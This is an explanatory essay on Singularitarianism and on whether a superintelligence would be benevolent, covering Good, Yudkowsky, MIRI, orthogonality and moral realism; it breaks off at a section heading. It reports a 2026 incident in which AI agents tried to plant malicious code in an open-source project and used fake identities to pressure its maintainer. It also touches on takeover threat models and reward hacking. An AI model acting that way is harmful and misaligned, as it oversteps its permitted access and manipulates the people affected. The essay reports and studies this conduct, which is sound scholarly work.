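# Would the Singularity be benevolent, and who may bet humanity on it?

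## What did Singularitarians believe?

Singularitarianism is the view that creating an intelligence greater than our own is desirable, and that people should work to make it happen. It developed on internet mailing lists in the late 1990s among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Singularitarians mostly used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expected to follow. They thought this change would lead to superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every kind of thinking.

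Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, a guide for newcomers written in the movement's early years, told readers to expect "general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering", and lives as long as anyone wanted. Worley reported that Singularitarians' guesses at the date of the Singularity all fell between the time of writing and about 2030. He thought the chance of disaster was high for the moment, because any AI that people then knew how to build would probably be stupid or hostile. He expected research on Friendly AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to be benevolent, to reduce the danger within a few years, and he saw no case for delay.

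### Good's intelligence explosion

The reasoning behind these hopes goes back to a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. The reasoning has three steps.

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
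2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Some popular versions of the quotation end there, including the one in organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings. The original sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this condition in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced by Bookmate. Good also opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. So the case for haste and the worry about control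 were both present from the start, and none of the three steps addresses what goals the machine would have.

The third step doesn't follow from the second alone either, because a machine might improve on its makers' work and then find the next improvement much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist at the centre of the Singularitarian movement, supplied the missing condition in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had co-founded. Each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom must in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.8, one improvement leads to five in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit.

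A later paper, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, splits the loop into AI that improves software, AI that improves chip designs and AI that improves chip production. The software loop is the fastest because it has to wait only for new models to be trained, while the production loop has to wait for new factories. These loops are no longer purely hypothetical. In early November 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #193*). In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

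### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Good never used the word "Singularity" in that argument, and people who use it mean different things. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the Singularity as part of a long history of accelerating technology. The modest version of this view is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Under a stronger version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045.

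A second school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, uses "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. Its modest claim is that smarter minds can build still smarter ones, and its strong claim is that this process runs away to superintelligence at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons.

The word was used in the third sense before the other two. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is a 1983 article in the magazine *Omni* by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress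 in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote in the same paper, there would be merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge considered the event a singularity because human foresight fails at that point.

The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 denies Vinge's limit on foresight, and also denies that progress will change pace once machines do the inventing. Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the schools together, but the movement's own literature had done the same. Worley's FAQ opens with the quickening pace of invention since the origin of language, moves to an AI that redesigns its own processor, and ends at a horizon nobody can see past. In the middle part, the AI doubles its speed, so the next doubling takes half as long, and the one after that a quarter. If the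 first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years, which is how Worley could define the Singularity as the time when technology progresses "infinitely fast". The sum is right, but it assumes that doubling the processor's speed always halves the design time and that no physical limit stops the doublings.

Good and Vinge both described the arrival of minds greater than ours, which is the part of their accounts that matters for whether the outcome would be good.

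### From believer to activist

The word "Singularitarian" at first covered both people who wanted such minds and people who only expected them. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined it in 1991. He belonged to the Extropians, a strongly individualist group of transhumanists. In a glossary posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) gives the original meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity" and his replacement meaning as a Singularity activist, or "friend of the Singularity".

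The entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, quotes a later recollection that Yudkowsky wanted to build a movement, asked Potts for ownership of the word "Singularitarian" and got it. Other people soon used the word more broadly. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", which applies it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Some people apply it to anyone who predicts a Singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

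### The Singularitarian Principles

The activist meaning comes from a document dated 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, and who works to that end. An earlier draft had tried to make every principle an absolute test, one that would hold even for an AI that called itself a Singularitarian. That required so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. Four survived as definitional:

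- Singularity. Adherents might picture anything from very fast economic growth that ends hunger to a planet turned into computers, with every human living as software in a private paradise. Yudkowsky thought the picture would shape a person's character but ought to make little difference to where they put their effort.
- Activism. A Singularitarian acts to make a Singularity more likely. Yudkowsky even put figures on it: 25% for helping when an opportunity comes along, 50% for seeking opportunities out, 80% for planning and creating them.
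- Ultratechnology. The Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with machines. Someone who privately took it for Armageddon could still join, provided the belief stayed out of the engineering.
- Globalism. The Singularity has to be for everyone. A person who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind does not qualify. A person who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity does, if they expect to die with the others.

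The other five are descriptive. Yudkowsky offered them as opinions that most Singularitarians shared to some degree:

- Apotheosis. The prize is endless growth for every human being, in mind and in length of life. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be out of reach.
- Solidarity. Humanity's best chance of survival lies in reaching the Singularity as fast as possible, before somebody builds a superweapon.
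- Intelligence. Greater minds would find arguments about how to choose that humans have missed, just as humans have found arguments that no Neanderthal would have understood. Yudkowsky called this the ultimate reason he was a Singularitarian.
- Independence. Each Singularitarian pursues the goal as a personal one, and needs neither help nor permission from the rest.
- Nonsuppression. Singularitarians should not try to stop other people's technologies, including those they think dangerous. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines with molecular precision, to bring on a short war across the whole planet. He opposed a ban all the same, because a ban in the democracies would hand the work to rogue states and terrorists.

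Yudkowsky denied that these principles were "articles of faith". People could challenge or abandon most of them and still be Singularitarians, and he claimed no special authority over the list. A Singularitarian could regard the Singularity as a means to some other end, or as merely better than the alternatives. But they had to think it desirable in some sense, because that was part of what the word meant, so the freedom to dissent did not cover the belief that critics would most want to examine.

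### The Singularity Institute and MIRI

The movement soon had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky told supporters that the charity meant in the long run to "directly implement the Singularity". It would build a "seed AI", a program that repeatedly rewrites itself into something better until it becomes the first AI to exceed human intelligence.

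Yudkowsky soon stopped assuming that such a mind would be good simply because it was intelligent, and the Singularity Institute changed its aims accordingly. In a later summary of its views, the institute declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. Its staff reasoned that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying to change it.

Then, in December 2012, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for future business and technology leaders, took over the institute's annual conference, and the institute agreed to rename itself so that nobody would confuse the two. When it announced its new name, MIRI (2013) cited market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". It said its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

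MIRI has since almost reversed its view of how to do that. It now holds that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, with methods anything like today's, the most likely outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in a 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI published a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the United States and China would first ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and other countries would join later. By 2025, about thirty models had each used more than ten times that amount. As a last resort, the treaty would permit military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence.

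The delay MIRI wants clearly breaches Nonsuppression. Yudkowsky had written in the *Principles* that "when ultratechnology is outlawed, only outlaws will have ultratechnology." MIRI is no longer in a hurry, but it has not given up on superintelligence. It objects to present methods, and it wants the delay partly to allow research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

### Who uses the word now

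The futurist David Wood is one of the few people who still call themselves Singularitarians. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he says the label commits him to six opinions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. They are that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades, that it would change human life fundamentally, that people would find it very hard to control, that some outcomes would be terrible, and that others would be wonderful. A firm opponent of building AGI could agree with all six. Wood's definition moves back towards Potts's, in which a Singularitarian is someone who takes the prospect seriously.

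The word is more common among critics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made it the S in "TESCREAL", an acronym they coined in 2023 for seven overlapping movements. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, lists the others as transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideas supplies much of the motive for the race to build AGI, and they connect it with eugenics. Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The ancestry of Singularitarians' ideas cannot settle whether they were mistaken, because a goal's origins don't determine whether it is worth reaching.

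The *Principles* mix three questions, and separating them helps in judging whether Singularitarians were mistaken. The first is whether a superintelligence would be good, for us or by any standard at all. The second is whether anyone could know this beforehand. Yudkowsky quoted Vinge on the limits of foresight in the same document that offered the hope of Apotheosis. The third is who may decide to go ahead. Independence and Globalism come closest to answering this, but neither requires a Singularitarian to ask anyone outside the movement. Someone could be certain that a superintelligence would be kind to everybody and still deny that a few programmers have any right to build one without asking.

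## Would a more intelligent being be a better one?

Some Singularitarians expected a superintelligence to be good without anyone making it good. Three arguments support this hope. People work out ethics by thinking, so a mind that thinks better should arrive at better ethics. There may be moral truths, which a superintelligence would discover and act on. And humans seem to have grown less violent as they advanced, so a more advanced being might be gentler still. Each argument has a weak premise that is easy to miss unless it is stated.

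### Ethics as a product of intelligence

The young Yudkowsky relied on the link between thinking and ethics. In a later essay, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls meeting the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life creating one. Somebody objected that being a good person takes wisdom and has nothing to do with intelligence. He took this for denial, since he had put together his own code of ethics by thinking. Superintelligence, he concluded, must bring "supermorality", an inference he came to regard as his real wrong turn. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

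1. People use intelligence to work out what is right.
2. A superintelligence would therefore work it out better than people do.
3. A mind that works out what is right will do it.
4. So a superintelligence would behave better than people do.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality" because, he argued, it is the essence of decision. He assumed, without saying so, that a mind that knows what is right will do it. But bad decisions, such as how to rob a bank, also take intelligence.

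His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which nobody can explain to a chimpanzee. Two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Betraying scores more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet only once get 1 point each.

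Repeated meetings can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates until the other betrays, then always betrays, and the chance of another round is always *d*. Cooperating throughout scores 3/(1 − *d*) points on average, while betraying now scores 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *d* is one half or more. So it takes intelligence to see why selfish players should cooperate.

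The calculation includes no concern for the other player, though. Cooperation scores higher because the victim can retaliate. If one player is strong enough to take 5 points in every round, betrayal is worth 5/(1 − *d*), which is more than cooperation at every value of *d*. In *Benevolence*, JoshuaFox (2012) argues, citing a paper Fox had written with Carl Shulman, that kindness is useful to an AI as a means only while humans are roughly its equals in power. Our punishments and rewards would matter little to a superintelligence.

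In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung identifies the more general mistake of assuming that skill at moral reasoning determines a being's goals. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at answering questions about what one ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without caring about morality.

Dung also discusses a more cautious version of the argument by another philosopher, Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that became very intelligent would normally develop moral sensitivity too, and its makers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. This would make a good superintelligence likely rather than certain. Dung's objection still applies, because a mind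 can reliably detect suffering, as a torturer does, without caring about it.

People keep making new versions of the argument. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, a logical contradiction. Morari reasons partly from the principle that understanding something requires an internal representation of it, and partly from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to handle. A machine that controlled a world full of people would need a detailed model of them, but it could use that model to harm them, as a confidence trickster uses an understanding of the victim.

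People may keep inferring goodness from intelligence because the inference comes naturally. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one, 353 people in the UK read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, described as high or low in intelligence. The researchers told them to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants still rated the more intelligent agent's motives as better, on questions about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

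In another study, 362 people considered an AI or a human that suddenly became far more intelligent. Perceived moral motivation rose for both, but the standardised effect was 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the human. People apparently infer good motives from intelligence more readily in machines, about which they know less. They didn't consistently think a smarter AI was less dangerous, so they believed in its good intentions but still had some fear of what it could do.

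Experience with today's AI may also encourage people to infer that greater intelligence brings better morals. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, including training on human ratings of the models' answers. Someone who credited the models' intelligence instead would wrongly expect the same agreement from a capable model whose developer had skipped that training.

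### Moral truth and motivation

The argument from moral truth tries to supply the missing link between knowing what is right and doing it. Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the case for fearing superintelligence assumes that a superintelligence need not be benevolent. Kantian traditions in ethics reject that assumption. On the Kantian view that Müller describes, citing a 2010 discussion by the philosopher David Chalmers, greater rationality brings a better understanding of what is moral and a better ability to act on it. Dung takes a precise version of the argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström:

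1. Moral realism is true: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Any mind that judges it ought to do something wants to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would want to do what it ought to do.

All three premises have to hold. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence has nothing to discover, and its "better" ethics is only a different set of preferences.

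If moral truths exist, a superintelligence might still miss them. Physicists can run experiments that prove a theory wrong, but there is no agreed experiment for testing a moral claim. Moral realists can answer that mathematicians don't rely on experiments either, and cleverer minds still discover more mathematics. But mathematicians mostly share their starting points, while people who disagree about ethics often don't. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights could both reason flawlessly and never agree.

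The premise about motivation is the hardest to defend. Socrates held a strong form of it, that nobody does wrong knowingly. Philosophers now call the view moral internalism. Externalists disagree, and think a person can know what is right and have no motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey doesn't settle the matter, but anyone who stakes a great deal on this argument is relying on a combination of views that most experts seem to reject.

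Many internalists also hold a view too weak to show that a superintelligence would act morally. They say that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition, which a machine might not meet. Others allow that stronger desires can override moral motivation, and a superintelligence might have such desires.

Strong internalism has no such exceptions, so Dung grants it for the sake of argument. On this view, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and feel no pull towards doing it. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no pull towards following it. A strong internalist accepts that this person could exist, but says that the professor isn't making real moral judgements and is using words like "ought" without fully meaning them. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could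 tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that its remark was insincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

I think this reply does more damage than it first appears to.

If wanting to do right is part of making a moral judgement, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a mind will make any. A defender who uses this view to explain why a superintelligence would be motivated to do right can therefore no longer assume that it would come to know the moral truth.

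Myers and Everett mention a Kantian argument that relies on consistency instead. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must value its own freedom and well-being, because it needs them to achieve anything. If it claims a right to them because it is an agent, it has to grant the same right to every other agent or contradict itself. In 2008 Mark Waser suggested that AI systems would converge on a morality in this way. The weak point is the claim to a right, because an agent can want freedom, and take it by force, without thinking that anybody owes it anything. Such an agent doesn't contradict itself when it ignores everyone else.

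### The AISI test of July 2026

A recent incident bears on whether knowing what is right motivates a being to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether people could misuse leading AI models for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the tests are run with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). The attempt to insert the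 code was the most serious incident.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Such an attack counts against the premise about motivation only if the attacker knew it was wrong.

Mythos 5 would plausibly have called such an attack wrong if asked in a separate conversation, since capable models tend to share human moral intuitions. If so, it knew the right answer and acted against it, which is a problem for anyone who expects good conduct to follow from moral knowledge. An internalist could reply that Mythos 5 never made a sincere moral judgement, though that reply has the drawback already described. Another possible reply is that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it while busy with a task, as people do.

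The incident is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because Mythos 5 isn't one and a Kantian could reply that a partly rational mind will be only partly moral. If a cleverer successor behaved better, that wouldn't prove the Kantian right either, because the improvement could come from its developer's safety training rather than its greater intelligence.

### The orthogonality thesis

The standard statement of the opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles (orthogonal) to each other, and claims that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. The few exceptions include very stupid systems, which may lack the memory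 for complicated goals, and intelligent systems that urgently want to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

Intelligence, as Bostrom uses the word, is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is the main reason a more intelligent being need not be a better one. A program that finds the quickest route to a bank helps a driver who plans to rob it as much as one who plans to deposit money. Stuart Armstrong once asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it began to feed the hungry. His point was that greater skill need not change a program's goal.

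Bostrom also thinks that our experience of other people misleads us about other kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had almost identical brains compared with the range of possible minds, even though they seem about as different as two people could be. An alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a goal would be easier to program than anything resembling human values.

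David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire offers some support. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs.

The thesis is also compatible with moral realism. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, and therefore highly intelligent in the relevant sense. A superintelligence might similarly be blind to moral truth and still be very good at getting what it wanted.

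Two further arguments concern machines that could exist. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible. His examples include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run in full. Dung argues from current practice in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to get as much reward as it can and the designer decides what earns reward. Designers can train a system to excel at almost any target, even a silly one. Game-playing systems have learned to collect points for ever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its makers intended.

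Dung cautions that nobody knows whether a system could acquire all of a superintelligence's abilities from just any reward. If only particular rewards could produce those abilities, that would also limit the goals such a system could have. Dung adds that systems trained by other methods may not have final goals in this sense at all.

A different challenge came from Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued in 2022 that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. The machine that overpowers humanity has general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The machine that wants only paperclips has instrumental intelligence, which is just the ability to achieve goals. According to Dung, Müller and Cannon concluded that the orthogonality thesis is false on the meaning that the argument for existential risk requires. They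 are right that the two meanings differ, but a machine with enough skill at planning, persuasion and engineering could defeat us without good judgement about its aims.

The thesis is still only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. It also doesn't establish how likely a bad superintelligence is. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it is compatible with the view that intelligence makes goodness more likely.

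### Could a reflective AI revise its goals?

A moral realist's best reply begins with how modern AI is made. Nobody writes a final goal into it in the way the paperclip story suggests. Developers train it, and it ends up with a mix of habits and aims, including a habit of reflection. A machine able to outwit humanity would know all of moral philosophy. It might reflect on whether its aims were worth pursuing and change them if it found no good reason to pursue them. Similarly, evolution shaped people to have children, but many think about it and decide not to.

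Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final goals. A machine whose final goal is as many paperclips as possible might predict a million paperclips if it keeps this goal and ten if it becomes compassionate. It has to compare these futures by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. It may well understand the case for compassion, but it has no motive to be persuaded by it.

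Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent might already want to become compassionate. It might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. He also observes that humans often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what they are. This last point helps the realist considerably, because if training leaves an AI with aims as vague as ours, it has no exact goal to protect, and reflection could change its aims.

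Dung doubts that the comparison with humans holds. One reason is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems wrong about food, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. Dung's stronger reason is that an AI's reasoning and goals may be less closely connected than a human's, because reward may fix the AI's goals by a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning.

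Even if the realist is right and a superintelligence would revise its goals, it might not improve them. Reflection makes a person's aims more consistent, but a slightly selfish person can achieve consistency by becoming thoroughly selfish. Reflection would reliably lead to goodness only if every starting point led to the moral truth, which is the premise that realists had trouble defending earlier. And if reflection can correct a badly made AI's goals, it might also weaken a well-made AI's commitment to good ones.

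### Did humans grow kinder as they advanced?

Some people prefer to argue from history. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons for not worrying about AI, reports the observation that humans became "nicer, less violent, and more inclusive" as they advanced culturally and intellectually. Some writers have extended this pattern to superintelligence. They need three premises:

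1. Humans became less violent as they advanced.
2. Their growing intelligence was the cause.
3. Greater intelligence would have the same effect on a machine.

Even if the decline in violence is real, the claim about its cause is doubtful. Human brains have changed little over recorded history, while laws, courts, trade and schools have changed enormously. Several of these work by making people depend on one another or fear punishment, and a superintelligence might not depend on others or fear punishment. The New God Argument, a religious argument, uses similar reasoning to get from advancement to compassion.

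Reasoning probably played some part in turning people against slavery. Campaigners gave arguments, and people changed their minds. But those arguments appealed to sympathy that readers already had, and we can't assume that a machine would share it.

The most relevant comparison is how humans have treated less intelligent animals. That record is mixed, since industrial societies have passed laws against cruelty to animals but also invented factory farming.

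The historical argument fails because the likely causes of the trend it extends are things that humans have and an AI might lack. Yampolskiy answers the argument by saying that the orthogonality thesis directly demonstrates that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and a forecaster who extends a trend isn't claiming that exceptions are impossible, so the thesis can't refute the forecast.

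### Good for whom?

Even if one of these arguments did succeed, and a superintelligence would be morally better than any human, it might still be bad for humans. Yudkowsky had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical" and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. In the revised *Principles* of 2001, he still thought the first part "probably true" but marked the second "unknown".

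Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, argues that a mind that could take every creature's point of view would have no more reason to favour humans than to favour one human race. Pearce finds it unclear why such a mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on living in our present form. A benevolent superintelligence that counted the interests of pigs and chickens might first stop us from eating them.

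Yudkowsky went further and considered a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god associated with destruction, in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He suggested that all of humanity might still share the goal of creating one, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He preferred Apotheosis, but refused to hope for one that went against "the ultimate good". He wrote that if superintelligences concluded that humans should cease to exist, perhaps they would be right, and humans who understood the matter well enough would agree.

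The comparison with old age ignores that people who die of old age have usually had most of their lives and leave others behind. Extermination would cut short the life of every child and end every project that people had hoped would outlast them. Calling a superintelligence "something better" also assumes the point in dispute. A superintelligence that killed everyone to make paperclips would be cleverer than us, but it would be better only if cleverness were what mattered. So the Shiva-Singularity depends on the same arguments from intelligence to goodness, which don't guarantee that a superintelligence would be good.

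Others have held the view with fewer reservations. Yampolskiy reports that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings, and cites the same work for a prediction that the "species dominance debate" over this question will end in a global war. People who hold such views tend to see humans as mostly harmful to the planet and to think replacing them with more advanced sentient beings would be good overall. A related view is that we shouldn't impose our values on our "mind children", because that would be a kind of forced assimilation. But a new AI has no earlier values to suppress, and its makers will influence what it values whether they choose carefully or leave it to chance.

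*When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres, 2014) gives the most explicit argument for letting a superintelligence replace humanity. Torres, who later helped to coin "TESCREAL", argues that if the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, and a single superintelligence could be happier than all humans put together, then failing to create one would deprive the universe of enormous value, much as human extinction would. On the same assumptions, letting it destroy us once it existed could be right. Torres compares this to building a house without asking the worms, beetles and squirrels on the site. The conclusion would hold even for a machine that enjoyed torturing people, if its enjoyment were great enough.

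Many readers will take that last case as a reason to reject the assumption that only total happiness counts. A utilitarian who accepts that assumption can still object that intelligence doesn't obviously bring happiness, and that a machine that felt nothing would add none, however intelligent it was. The argument also depends on the assumption that humans and the machine can't both survive. If a superintelligence could be happy on such a scale, it could presumably leave us one planet and lose little happiness by doing so.

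Yampolskiy replies that most people don't want humanity to be replaced, "perhaps because of a strong inherent pro-human bias". Calling this a bias concedes too much, because wanting one's children to live isn't a bias in the way that misjudging evidence is. A preference for the most intelligent being also needs defending. Nobody thinks that a brilliant person may kill a less intelligent one and take their house, so de Garis's followers have to explain why intelligence would give a machine a right that it doesn't give a human.

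Someone who trusts a superintelligence to find the moral truth has to accept the uncomfortable possibility that it might conclude humanity should go extinct. Dung remarks that if our extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But a machine that had discovered this would treat us the same way as one that merely wanted our atoms, and either could offer an argument for our extinction too difficult for any human to check.

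## Can it be right to build a superintelligence before knowing what is right?

The young Yudkowsky was willing to leave humanity's fate to a superintelligence because of his meaning-of-life argument, worked out in the late 1990s, which concludes that building a superintelligence is right even if nobody knows what is right. The argument began as a slogan in *Sites*, a mailing-list announcement of his new web pages, where Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he thought the real meaning of life was still unknown. A few weeks later, he defined the real one as a "self-justifying goal", meaning one worth pursuing for its own sake and not because evolution made us want it.

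### The argument in 1998

In December 1998, Yudkowsky told a transhumanist mailing list that his desire for the Singularity followed from a chain of logic so short that he defied anyone to find a shorter one. Alejandro Dubrovsky, another subscriber, asked to see it. In reply, Yudkowsky (1998) posted an argument that amounts to this:

1. Either something matters or nothing does.
2. If nothing matters, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility gives no reason to choose one action over another. We can therefore act as if something matters.
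3. Humans don't know what matters and have no obvious way to find out by themselves.
4. A superintelligence could probably find out, and would then do what is right.
5. So we should build one.

The second step resembles a student choosing which chapter to revise for an exam that may not take place. If there is no exam, her choice won't affect her marks, so she should choose as if there will be one, even if she doesn't believe there will. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in a 1999 message to Bostrom that an AI could "act as if" some goal had value without assuming that one did.

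Yudkowsky (1999) published a version for general readers the same year, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. It opened with the claim that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He meant this as a way of finding out what life is for, rather than as the answer itself. He set aside the ultimate purpose of the universe and asked what the intelligent choice would be in the meantime.

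In 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* to disown it. He worked from memory because he found his old writing too painful to reread, but the reconstruction largely matches the 1998 post. It adds a reply to people who feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. According to the reply, they either thought extinction was right, and so had no complaint, or thought nothing was right, and so had no grounds for objecting to a superintelligence. The reply leaves out what most of them feared, which was that a superintelligence would do something wrong.

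Yudkowsky's 2008 account is also a little unfair to his younger self. He recalled that he hadn't thought to state the assumption that by "right" people mean a logic able to compel any mind. But he had noticed most of this assumption at the time and thought it was safe to make. The 1998 post explicitly lists the assumption that moral questions have a single answer, the same for every observer. In another post from the period, he defined objective morality as something that roughly corresponds to human goals and also motivates superintelligences.

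### What drops out of the calculation

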